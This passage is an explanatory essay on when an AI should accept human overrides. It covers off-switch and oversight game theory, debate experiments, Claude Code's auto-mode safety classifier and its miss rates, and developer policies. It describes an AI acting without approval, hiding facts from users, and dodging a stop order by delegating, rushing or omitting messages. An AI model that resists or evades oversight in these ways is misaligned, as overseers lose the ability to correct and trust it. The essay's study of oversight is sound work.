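Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ, the robot's expected gain from deferring, is never negative if the human is rational, and is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The human's decision gives the robot free information about U, the action's value to the human, and free information can't make a rational decision-maker worse off. The robot gains only if the human's choice depends on U. If a lightning strike were as likely to switch off a helpful robot as a harmful one, the robot would gain nothing by leaving itself exposed.

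No override in this game is wrong, because the human knows what the action is worth to her and the robot knows nothing that she doesn't. The robot's incentive to wait for her decision shrinks as she becomes less reliable. If she decides wrongly in a share q of cases, waiting is worth 7 − 10q, which beats acting at once only if q is below 30%. A robot that is certain of the action's value to her, U, gains nothing by waiting and loses whenever she errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

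Real people fall between the toddler and the perfectly rational human. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg et al., 2017) shows how to work out the robot's best choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, using just five statistics.

### The File Deletion Game

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, changed the model so that each side can know something the other doesn't. In their main example, a human wants an AI to delete some files. Her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI gets the code for the job from another agent. The code is equally likely to be legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0, and only the AI knows which.

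The table shows what running the code is worth to both of them. Not running it is worth 0.

| Human's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

Suppose the AI always waits for approval. A human with version 1.0 faces an even chance of +3 or −5, an average of −1, so she blocks the code, which yields 0. With version 2.0 she faces an even chance of −1 or +5, an average of +2, so she allows it. The four combinations are equally likely, so the average payoff is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

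The human and the AI do better if the AI runs legacy code at once and waits for the human's decision only when it has modern code. The human behaves as before, blocking on version 1.0 and allowing on version 2.0. The average payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4, and Garber and colleagues show that no other pair of strategies does as well.

The difference comes from a wrongful override. Running legacy code is worth +1 on average given what the AI knows, but a human with version 1.0 blocks it because she can't tell it apart from modern code, which would crash her computer. She reasons perfectly and shares the AI's goal, so only missing information can explain the override.

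She also has information that the AI needs, as two further arrangements show:

| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| The AI decides alone and never asks | 0.5 |
| The AI always waits | 1 |
| The AI runs legacy code and waits with modern code | 1.75 |
| The AI tells her which code it has, then waits | 2 |

In the last arrangement, she knows both facts and can allow exactly the two combinations worth running. An AI that can pass on everything it knows therefore never has to act alone. In this game, the AI acts alone to make up for information the rules don't let it share.

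### Who should decide

Garber and colleagues identify two cases in which one side can safely make every decision. They call the AI's observations *redundant* if they add nothing to the human's:

O_A ⊥ S | O_H

Here S is the true state of the world, and O_A and O_H are what the AI and the human observe. The formula means that the AI's observations add no information about S beyond what the human's observations provide. In that case, as in the original off-switch game, the AI loses nothing by always deferring. If instead the human's observations add nothing to the AI's, the AI loses nothing by never deferring. Neither side has to know everything for these results to hold.

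The reviewer with ten lines of the log has no information the agent lacks, unless the reviewer has also heard about something like the contract in the export folder. In that case, the instruction to stop might be the agent's only sign of it.

Between these extremes, one might expect an AI to defer more as the human learns more. Garber and colleagues show that the opposite can happen. In a variant of the game, the human's system may be version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and there are two types of code:

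| Human's system | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the AI should always wait. She allows the code on version 2.0 and blocks it on the other two, for an average of 1. If she can see the whole number, the best plan is for the AI to run type A code at once and wait only with type B. She then blocks type B code on version 1.0 and allows it on the others. The average rises to 4/3, although the AI waits half as often. Always waiting would give 7/6, because she would have to make the same decision for both types of code on a given version.

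The AI asks the human only when the code is type B, so she can infer the type from being asked. Her extra knowledge made this signal more useful, but it works only if the AI doesn't ask about type A. Taking information away from the AI can also make it defer less.

A little communication can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues show that, however many different messages an AI can already send, there is a game in which adding one more changes its behavior from always waiting to hardly ever waiting. Always waiting becomes safe again only when the AI can report everything it has seen.

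In these examples, less deference leaves the human better off. More information never lowers the payoff when both sides play the best available strategies, but it can if the human doesn't consider why the AI is asking, which Garber and colleagues regard as a realistic limit on human reasoning. An AI that shared her goals could then have a reason to keep her less informed.

Emmons and colleagues (2024) had already found incentives of this kind in *assistance games*, the wider class of models in which an AI tries to satisfy a human's preferences without fully knowing them. They showed that even the best possible assistant may sometimes have to interfere with what the human observes. One reason is that if a person chooses somewhat erratically, an assistant can improve her choices by hiding facts that would tempt her towards a bad option. This result is worrying because someone who discovered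 the interference could not easily tell such an assistant from one that was hiding evidence for its own ends.

### An evaluator who knows very little

Even a poorly informed human can be worth asking about some things. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies an agent that chooses at each step whether to act alone or ask, while a human chooses whether to trust it or check. The human can change the agent's action only if the agent asks and the human checks. Nobody can stop the agent if it acts alone, which might be realistic when forcing an agent to stop is impractical.

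In one simulation, the agent had learned an efficient route across a grid before the researchers put lava in its way. The simulated human didn't know where the agent was going and, when asked, picked a random move that avoided the lava. The two still learned to work together. The agent asked when it got close to lava, acted alone otherwise, and reached its goal without touching any lava. The human knew much less about the task but could reliably avoid lava, which was what mattered when the agent asked.

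Overman and Bayati also prove that, under certain conditions, an agent can't gain by acting alone more often at the human's expense. They split each side's expected reward into two parts:

V_AI = Φ + U_AI(human's behaviour)

V_H = Φ + U_H(AI's behaviour)

The human's and the agent's payoffs share a term, Φ, and each payoff also has its own term, U_H for the human and U_AI for the agent. The agent can't affect U_AI by changing its own behaviour, so if it gains by asking less, Φ must have risen, which also benefits the human. The agent's behaviour can still affect U_H, so the proof needs a further assumption, based on the idea that asking is a burden, to ensure that a fall in U_H doesn't cancel that benefit.

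They then trained two language models with 30 billion parameters, one as the agent and one as the human, on simulated tasks with risks such as giving the wrong guests access to a smart lock. The models learned to ask and check mainly at the risky steps, and safety violations fell.

Overman and Bayati treat their conditions as a specification that a designer should meet by setting the rewards correctly. Their guarantee doesn't cover an agent whose real aims differ from those rewards.

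### What the models assume

Garber and colleagues make four assumptions that matter for real AI systems:

- **Shared goals.** The AI and the human receive the same payoff, so the AI never acts alone for reasons of its own.
- **A rational human.** In the main results, she also knows the AI's strategy and works out what its silence or its question implies.
- **A single round.** Nobody learns from the result, and an AI that acts alone doesn't lose anyone's trust.
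- **Free feedback.** Asking takes no time or effort. Freedman and Gleave (2022) showed that the main results of the original off-switch game depend on this.

If asking takes a lot of time or effort, an AI has more reason to act alone. Assuming a single round leaves out a reason to defer, because a human who sees an AI accept overrides can gradually learn how often it was right. The assumption of shared goals matters most, because developers don't know whether it holds for their systems.

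### The case for acting on better information

An AI that obeys every instruction to stop will sometimes give up something valuable for no benefit. In the main example from earlier, 79% of overrides were wrong. In the File Deletion Game, an AI that always waits loses 0.75 of a possible 1.75, even though the human makes no reasoning errors.

In the same game, however, the AI could get 2 by telling the human what it knows. The agent with the export folder can do this by quoting the line in which the user agreed, which the reviewer can check in seconds. The argument for acting alone is strong only when the AI can't explain itself in time, or when the human couldn't understand or check the explanation. The mechanic who can say only that the engine sounds wrong has this problem, and an AI might have it with a pattern spread across millions of records. But in those cases people are also least able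 to tell whether the AI knows more.

The argument also depends heavily on shared goals. Suppose modern code on version 1.0 would wipe the disk, at a cost of 100 instead of 5. A company can require approval for every run, which still yields 1 on average, or let the AI run legacy code without asking, which still yields 1.75 if the AI is well-meaning. Now suppose the AI may in fact care only about getting code to run. Given permission to act alone, it would run modern code too, for an average of (3 − 1 − 100 + 5)/4 = −23.25. A 3% chance of having this AI is enough to cancel the benefit of the permission:

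0.97 × 1.75 + 0.03 × (−23.25) = 1

At the original cost of 5, the chance would have to be 60%. So an AI that people have good reason to trust should have some freedom to act without approval when the possible damage is small. The calculation assumes that the company can enforce the approval rule, since an instruction alone might not restrain an AI with bad aims.

A rule that an AI must always wait for approval is also easier to police, because every unapproved run is a visible breach. If the AI may act whenever it knows better, a well-meaning AI and a dangerous one can leave identical logs.

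### The case for accepting the override

As the 3% figure suggests, the strongest reason for an AI to accept an override is that people can't yet verify its aims. Training can distort those aims, particularly when raters see only part of what the AI does. The AI may not be able to detect the distortion, because it would use the same distorted judgment to look for it.

However, checking an AI's aims is much harder than checking a single claim of fact. A reviewer can find out whether the user agreed to a deletion without settling whether the agent is trustworthy. Uncertainty about the agent's aims is a good reason for it to stop, but the reviewer should still check its claim while it waits.

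**A mistaken AI can feel just as sure as a correct one.** Suppose an evaluator who is right 70% of the time objects to an action, and the AI is right 99.9% of the time in cases like this. If their errors are independent, the odds that the action is right are 999 × (0.3/0.7), or about 428 to 1. Under the break-even rule from earlier, the AI should then give way only if a wrong action would do more than about 428 times as much harm as a wrongful block. But if AIs that feel this certain are right only 95% of the time, the odds are 19 × (0.3/0.7), or about 8 to 1, and the AI should give way if a wrong action would do ten times as much harm as a wrongful block.

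Telling an AI to resist only when it is certain wouldn't work, because AIs that are certain but wrong would also resist. Evaluators can be overconfident too. The answer is to compare each side's confidence with its record. People have less reason to discount an AI's judgment when it has a long record on similar cases.

**AIs often lack the human's context.** Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an off switch would be useful even if a robot knew a person's preferences exactly, because the robot might lack a crucial fact and choose an action the person knows would be disastrous. An agent that has read every line of a log may still not know that the user has changed her mind, that a lawyer has asked the company to preserve its files, or that a colleague is using the same folder.

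This argument is weaker when the evaluator is a program or a hired reviewer who sees only an extract from the agent's own log. But an agent usually can't tell how much the person giving the instruction knows. If it assumes it has seen everything relevant, it will be wrong in the cases where the instruction matters most.

**A wrongful block usually does less harm than an unchecked error.** An agent wrongly stopped from deleting a folder can delete it tomorrow, but if it wrongly goes ahead, it may destroy the only copy of a contract. When this is true, the AI should accept many overrides that it correctly thinks are probably wrong.

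But stopping is sometimes unsafe. A car that brakes in the fast lane may cause a crash, and a database moved halfway to a new system may be less usable than one moved completely or not at all. The harm also adds up when reviewers block thousands of good actions. An agent should therefore warn people in advance if part of its task would be dangerous to interrupt, so they can choose a safe point to stop.

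These arguments favour having an overruled AI stop and explain itself by default, though that default may weaken as people get better at checking AI systems. The override may still be wrong, and the evaluator may still have a duty to reconsider it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI added a section on human oversight to the Model Spec, its public description of how its GPT models should behave. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), describes the new rules. GPT's judgment may be wrong even when GPT is confident, and doesn't take priority over the legitimate decisions of the people responsible for governing it. GPT must cooperate when people with the proper authority monitor, correct or replace it, or shut it down, and must pause or abandon a task when told to. If it disagrees, it should raise its concerns through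 a legitimate channel where one exists.

OpenAI placed this principle at the highest of the document's five levels of authority, so no instruction in a conversation can override it. The previous version, from August, already barred models from trying to avoid shutdown but had no separate principle on cooperating with oversight. Under the new version, GPT must also treat the side effects of its actions as real even when a task appears to be a test, so an agent can't excuse damage by deciding that the situation was probably a simulation.

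The Spec takes a similar approach to ordinary users who seem to be making a mistake. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage saying that GPT may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". 日本時事新聞 describes an example in which a user who once asked GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a chocolate cake. GPT should ask whether the user means to make an exception, because ordering the cake without comment and refusing to order it both break the rules.

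OpenAI acknowledges some of the drawbacks. The passage that Mowshowitz quotes warns that a model that follows instructions only literally fails in the cases people didn't anticipate, where its abilities are most needed. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) accepts that models should follow the Spec's ranking of whose instructions come first even when some people would disagree with the result. The rules describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but OpenAI states that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as Cornelißen (2026) notes in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*.

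The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 addresses the better-informed AI more directly. If Anthropic tells Claude to pause or stop, Claude should comply and express any disagreement openly. Claude may decline to take part in work it considers wrong, as a conscientious objector would, but it may not resist correction through lies, sabotage or escape. Anthropic's main reason is that its training methods are imperfect, so a model could have mistaken beliefs or bad values without knowing it. The constitution also notes that Claude often has limited context, can't always verify what people tell it, and may be the target of deception.

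Anthropic concedes that Claude might be confident, and even correct, that resisting would be good, and that humans might agree if they had the same evidence. But they don't have it, and Anthropic wants them to be able to trust Claude based on what they can see. The company accepts that this rules out resistance even when it would be ethical. It hopes the losses will be small but admits they might not be.

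### Objecting and resisting

Both companies therefore allow an AI to object to an override but not to resist it. If the reviewer tells the agent not to delete the exports, the agent can stop, quote the user's agreement and ask somebody to look at the full log, leaving the decision with the reviewer. The agent would be resisting if it deleted the folder anyway, hid the reviewer's message or disabled the control that would stop it.

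Refusing to start a task is also different from refusing to stop one. If an agent declines to delete a folder, people can still delete it themselves, but if it won't stop deleting the folder, they can no longer choose to keep it. This is why Anthropic can allow conscientious objection and still forbid resistance to shutdown.

Some behaviour looks like compliance but has the same effect as resistance. An agent might hurry to finish before the instruction takes effect, or ask another agent to do the job. Mowshowitz reports that the new Spec rules out getting around a restriction by delegation or other indirect means. An agent might also quote the user's agreement but leave out a later message in which the user had second thoughts. The Spec forbids hiding or falsifying relevant information, which would exclude the well-meant interference that Emmons and colleagues found could be optimal. People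 may lose something when hiding a fact would have helped them, but they can still check what the AI is doing.

An agent's objections, like the warehouse robot's requests for review, are informative only if they are selective. Suppose the agent rechecks each case and objects to 80% of wrongful overrides but only 20% of sound ones. In the main example, the odds were 3.9 to 1 that the blocked action was right. An objection would multiply those odds by four, to about 15 to 1, as long as the recheck adds independent evidence. Those odds would justify allowing the action even if a wrong action did ten times as much harm as a wrongful block. Without an objection, the odds would fall to about 1 to 1, and the reviewer could uphold the override with more confidence.

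## What should evaluators be shown, and when should they defer?

When an agent objects to an override by quoting the user's agreement, the reviewer learns a fact that was missing from the ten lines. If the agent also argues that the deletion was sensible, the reviewer should bear in mind that it might argue just as well for a bad one. An organisation that wants fewer wrongful overrides can give its evaluators more of what the actor knew, but it has to decide what to pass on and who selects it. It can also restrict when evaluators may overrule if they still know less than the actor.

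### One adviser or two

Several experiments have tested what happens when a better-informed party explains itself to a judge who can't see the evidence. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, asked judges questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words that they weren't allowed to read. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. In *consultancy*, one adviser who could read the story argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. In *debate*, two such advisers argued for opposite answers. Advisers could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran a similar experiment with AI advisers and added judges who had no adviser.

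| Judges and advisers | No adviser | One adviser | Two advisers debating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges, human advisers (2023) | Not tested | 74% right | 84% |
| Human judges, GPT-4 as adviser (2023) | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Human judges, GPT-4 Turbo as adviser (2024) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI judges, GPT-4 Turbo as adviser (2024) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

An AI judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate recovered about three-fifths of the accuracy that AI judges lost by not seeing the story. The human debaters in the 2023 experiment revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, while lone human advisers revealed 5.8% and their judges were less accurate.

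A lone adviser arguing for the wrong answer can leave out the passage that would expose it. Such omissions were a factor in 52% of the mistakes judges made with a single human adviser, and dishonest human advisers fooled judges 40% of the time. But judges also rejected good advice. When GPT-4 argued alone for the right answer, they chose the wrong one 26% of the time, compared with 13% when it argued for the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 lied badly, so judges who caught it lying knew to choose the other answer, whereas they could never quite rule out that an honest adviser was lying.

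Better arguments don't solve this problem. Khan and colleagues found that greater persuasiveness made judges less accurate when they heard from a single adviser, but more accurate when they heard a debate.

Adding an opponent may lead evaluators to reject some correct answers they would otherwise have approved. In most of these experiments the researchers assigned each adviser a side, but Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also let an AI adviser choose which answer to defend. AI judges found a lone adviser just as convincing when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. When an opponent debated the adviser, the judges were much better at rejecting wrong choices but overruled slightly more correct ones.

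### When nothing is hidden from the judge

Debate helps more when the judge is missing a text. Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat a single adviser with an assigned side on all nine of their tasks, but it clearly beat unaided judging only on the tasks where the judge couldn't see the source article. Even on those tasks, debate did no better than letting the judge read the article.

Two later experiments hid no text from their human judges and measured the judges' accuracy before and after the advice. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues used little-known developments in science and technology, and chose judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic.

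| Topic | One adviser | Two advisers debating |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims (2025) | 61.4% before, 60.0% after | 63.2% before, 70.1% after |
| Science and technology (2026) | 51.3% before, 48.8% after | 41.3% before, 57.6% after |

In the COVID-19 experiment, a single adviser lowered the accuracy of judges with mainstream beliefs from 63.4% to 55.9%. Advice can therefore persuade an evaluator to abandon a correct view. Even after a debate, the judges in the 2026 experiment were right less than 60% of the time, which is a weak basis for overruling anyone.

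When AI models were the judges in the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such differences. They had one AI model solve a programming or logic problem and a second copy criticise the solution, though the critic was free to agree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. Hearing the critic helped the judge in three of five pairings of models, compared with hearing only from the model that wrote the solution. In those three, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected right solutions about as often as before. One of these judges, Claude Opus 4.5, had been too harsh without the critic, and its most common change was to accept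 a correct solution it had rejected.

In the two pairings that failed, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge did less checking of its own. Without a critic, one judge, gpt-oss-20B, worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts. With a critic, it did so in only 16% to 31%, and in the rest it summarised what each side had claimed.

Later rounds of argument made no measurable difference in any pairing. One independent critique may therefore be enough for a reviewer of AI agents, provided the reviewer checks it. The reviewer also needs to check the agent's own reasons. "The user agreed at two o'clock" is useful because the reviewer can look up the message, while "the user would obviously want this" gives the reviewer nothing to check.

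*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that in everyday use the evaluator is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, as in the single-adviser arrangement. The experiments probably exaggerate the dangers of this arrangement, since few real advisers defend the wrong answer half the time. But honesty is only a partial safeguard. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that the framing of truthful evidence can still affect how a judge interprets it.

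### A classifier that doesn't hear the agent's reasons

Anthropic took the opposite approach with Claude Code, its coding agent. In *auto mode*, a classifier built on a language model decides whether the agent may take riskier actions without asking the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own messages or the results its tools return. Anthropic removed the agent's messages so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It removed the tool results mainly because they might contain hostile instructions from outside.

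When Anthropic also showed the classifier the agent's messages and the tool results, it got worse at catching *overeager* actions, meaning ones that go beyond what the user authorised. When Anthropic hid those and the user's messages too, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for because it couldn't see their requests.

The chosen view still omits information the classifier sometimes needs. Suppose the agent asks whether it may delete the exports folder and the user types only "yes". The classifier would see the "yes" but not the question, so it might block a deletion the user had approved. It would have enough information if the user had typed "yes, delete the exports folder". Anthropic also accepts that when an agent names a specific job to cancel, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or made it up.

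The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick answer and leans towards blocking. If that answer is to block, the second stage reasons about the same material before deciding.

| | Harmless actions blocked (from 10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (from 52 real cases) |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Both stages have the same information, so the fall in wrongful blocks from 8.5% to 0.4% came from more careful judgment. But the share of dangerous actions that were missed also rose. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as authorising the action.

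A false alarm rate of 0.4% can still mean that most blocks are wrong. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the classifier would rightly block 83 out of 100,000 actions and wrongly block about 400. By the break-even rule, blocking would be worthwhile if a dangerous action did more than about five times as much harm as a wrongful block. That condition is easy to meet here, because a wrongful block usually leads to just one retry. The classifier sends the agent its reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to do the job.

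Showing each action to a person instead would probably catch fewer dangerous ones. In a later study, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment, where one permission request in each session displayed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers could read the command, so most of these failures look like inattention. They refused about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them careless, and the comparison didn't cover how often they or the classifier refused harmless commands.

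People seem to examine larger decisions more closely. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3% of its requests to run a single action. Some of that difference must come from taste, since a plan gives people more to disagree with. Still, a company whose reviewers have limited attention might do better to have them review a few plans than hundreds of commands.

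Apollo Research, an AI safety company, then tested the classifier for weaknesses, and Anthropic strengthened it, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. The share of test attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic's announcement gives no matching figure for wrongful blocks.

More context helped here, although adding the agent's messages and tool results had made an earlier version worse. One likely reason is that the new facts came directly from the computer system, so the agent could not slant them. They were also short and relevant to the decision. The same approach would suit the folder case, where the software could attach the user's original exchange with the agent to any deletion request.

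### Rating advice after its consequences

An evaluator who knows everything that has happened so far can still misjudge a decision by wrongly predicting its consequences. *RLHS* tests a remedy for AI training, which is to show evaluators a simulated outcome before collecting their feedback.

The main example is a shopping chatbot. A customer wants, for example, a television with 8K resolution and can learn a product's features only by asking the chatbot. In ordinary RLHF, the customer rates the chatbot right after the conversation. In RLHS, the customer rates it only after a language model has simulated what the customer buys and whether the product has the required feature. AI models played the customers during training, but 200 people then tried the finished chatbots.

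| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning how the purchase turned out | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Customers who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have seen no difference between a helpful chatbot and a harmful one. In one case, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

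The simulation doesn't have to be perfect. The chatbot's promises don't affect what the simulated customer finds in the box, so the chatbot can't earn a better rating by raising false hopes.

This is consistent with the evidence that reviewers who know an outcome judge the decision unfairly. Training averages over thousands of cases, in which good and bad luck largely cancel out. A reviewer looking at one patient who died has no such average and may blame the doctor for bad luck.

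The experiments concerned wrongful approvals. Simulated outcomes might also help with wrongful overrides by showing an evaluator what a blocked decision would have led to. But the simulator would need the facts that the evaluator lacks. If it had no record that the user had given permission, it would predict an angry user and reinforce the reviewer's mistake.

### Crediting feedback to what the rater believed

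If the evaluator's view can't be improved, developers can try to interpret the feedback in light of what the evaluator believed, as *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes. The paper describes a simulated robot hand that researchers were training to grasp a ball. Raters who watched it on video sometimes gave it a good mark when it was only hovering in front of the ball. If the developers know that the rater believed the hand had grasped the ball, they can treat the mark as praise for grasping rather than hovering.

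Lang and Forré don't assume that raters weigh every possible trajectory. They suppose instead that raters think in terms of *features*, such as "the folder is gone" or "the agent acted without permission". The rating is then:

rating = sum over features of (how strongly the rater believes the feature is present) × (how much the rater values it)

The true value has the same form but uses the features that were actually present. Developers can work out the values from the ratings and then apply them to what actually happened.

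In the folder example, the approved deletion was worth 1 to a rater who saw the whole log, and −3.5 to one who saw ten lines and was 90% sure the agent had no permission. The first rating shows that the feature "the folder is gone" is worth 1. If the developers know what the second rater believed, and v is the value of acting without permission, then:

1 + 0.9v = −3.5, so v = −5

The developers have learned from the low rating how much people dislike unauthorised deletions, which is useful. The real deletion was authorised, so its value is 1 + 0 × (−5) = 1, and training no longer discourages it.

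This fails if raters never notice a feature. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, a rater grades four pieces of code and overlooks the security flaw in one of them. The ratings contain no information about how much the rater dislikes security flaws, so a training method could assign flaws a positive value. Adding a fifth piece of code, in which the rater notices the flaw, solves the problem, even though the rater still misses the first flaw. A company could therefore get more from its partial-view ratings by also having people rate some complete logs.

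The difficult part is finding out what raters believe. Lang and Forré suggest using one large AI model to represent what happened and an adapted version of it to represent what a typical person would think had happened. The second model wouldn't have to match human beliefs exactly, as long as one could translate its features into human ones in the right way. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal, and their paper is purely theoretical.

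### Clear error and the sight of a witness

Courts have long dealt with evaluators who know less than the person they review. In US federal courts, the trial judge hears the witnesses, while an appeal court works mainly from a written record. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 52 therefore allows the appeal court to set aside a judge's findings of fact only if they are "clearly erroneous". The Supreme Court explained in *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1948) that the reviewing court must have a "definite and firm conviction" that the judge made a mistake.

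In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that an appeal court may not reverse a trial judge's plausible finding just because it would have decided differently. A hiring committee in a North Carolina town had chosen a young man over Phyllis Anderson, an experienced teacher, to run the town's recreation programme. The trial judge found that Anderson was better qualified and that the committee had rejected her because she was a woman. An appeal court read the same record, drew different conclusions and reversed the decision. The Supreme Court restored the trial judge's decision.

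Appeal courts give no such deference on questions of law, which they decide afresh. This division matches the difference between missing information and different standards. The trial judge may know more than the appeal court about what happened, but has no such advantage on what the law requires. Similarly, a reviewer might defer to an agent on whether the user agreed, but not on whether company policy accepts an agreement that is an hour old. The test also requires the appeal court to consider all the evidence, so the reviewer with ten lines could not apply it.

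One traditional reason for deferring on facts is that the trial judge could watch the witnesses and hear their tone of voice. Research on lie detection gives little support to this. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined experiments in which more than 24,000 people tried to tell lies from truths. Participants were right 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They recognised 47% of lies and 61% of truths, so they disbelieved 39% of truths. The likelihood ratio of disbelief is therefore 0.47/0.39, or about 1.2. If the prior probability that a witness is lying is 50%, a listener's disbelief raises it only to about 55%.

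Olin Guy Wellborn, a law professor, reviewed the earlier experiments in *Demeanor* (1991) and concluded that watching a witness doesn't help people judge credibility and may make them less accurate. People in these experiments did worse when they could see a speaker without hearing the words. Most of the experiments used brief statements by strangers with little at stake, so they can't show how well an experienced judge does after days of cross-examination.

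In *Anderson*, the Supreme Court also gave better reasons for the rule. It argued that trial judges become skilled at finding facts through practice, and that having appeal judges repeat the work would take a great deal of court time and add little accuracy. The Court therefore applied the rule even to findings based on documents, which trial and appeal judges can read equally well.

Other institutions should not assume that an actor learned something useful by being present. A manager who insists on the value of meeting job applicants in person may have no more useful information than a colleague who reads their files. Before deferring more to such a manager, an organisation should test whether the manager's decisions reflect information that isn't in the files. A drawback of the clear-error rule is that it protects the trial judge's mistakes as well as the correct findings.

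### When to ask, abstain or defer

The earlier calculation suggests that an evaluator should usually ask before overruling somebody, particularly if the objection depends on something missing from the record. "Where did the user agree to this?" is a better question than "Why did you do this?" because the actor can answer it with evidence, such as a message the evaluator can read, rather than with an argument. Writing down a provisional verdict before hearing the answer also helps the evaluator see whether a fact or merely the argument changed it.

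An evaluator who has seen too little to judge, and can't ask for more, should abstain. In debate experiments by Carro and colleagues, human judges were right 61.3% of the time overall, but 75% of the time in the 27.6% of verdicts where they put their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. The remaining verdicts, on which they could have abstained, must have been right only about 56% of the time, which is little better than chance.

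Confidence is an imperfect guide to when evaluators should abstain. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time. A more reliable method is for evaluators to list the facts their verdict depends on and check whether what they were shown could have included them. For the deleted folder, those facts might be whether the user agreed, whether the agreement still applied and whether a backup existed. An evaluator who saw only the last ten lines of a long log couldn't tell whether the user had agreed.

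An evaluator who can neither ask nor pass the case on has to weigh how likely each mistake is and how much harm it would do. The table shows how harmful a wrong action must be, as a multiple of the harm from a wrongful block, before overruling does less harm than deferring. As before, this assumes that errors are independent and that the action is equally likely beforehand to be right or wrong.

| Actor's record on similar decisions | Evaluator is right 70% of the time | Evaluator is right 90% of the time |
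|---|---|---|
| 70% right | 1 | 0.3 |
| 90% right | 3.9 | 1 |
| 99% right | 42 | 11 |

An evaluator who is right 70% of the time should therefore readily overrule a novice, but should overrule an actor with a 99% success rate only to prevent something very harmful. Twenty correct decisions in a row are not enough to establish a 99% rate, because they are consistent with a true rate as low as 86%, which would put the break-even ratio at about 2.7. It takes about 300 in a row to justify a 99% rate and its ratio of 42.

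The organisation must also check the record independently. If it counts every override as the actor's mistake, an actor who is often wrongly overruled will seem unreliable, and evaluators will feel justified in overruling that actor even more. The organisation can avoid this by having decisions re-reviewed blind and by letting randomly chosen overrides lapse.

Even a long record may not cover the case at hand. Safely deleting 300 temporary folders shows little about whether an agent should delete a customer database, and an AI with bad aims might behave well until the stakes were high. Auto mode therefore applies different rules to different actions. The agent can read files and edit the current project without consulting the classifier, because reading changes nothing and users can review the edits later. But the classifier is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets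 outside the company. For those, users must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Auto mode also limits how often the classifier can overrule the agent by handing decisions back to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Repeated blocks may mean that the agent keeps trying to do something it shouldn't, or that the classifier lacks a fact the user could easily supply. The classifier can't easily distinguish these cases, but the user often can.

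Evaluators can also choose a milder form of override. Pausing a deletion until the user replies protects the files almost as well as forbidding it, and does much less harm if the agent was right. Similarly, if a reviewer marking cases for training couldn't establish whether the user had agreed, the developers can leave the case out of the training data until somebody has read the rest of the log.
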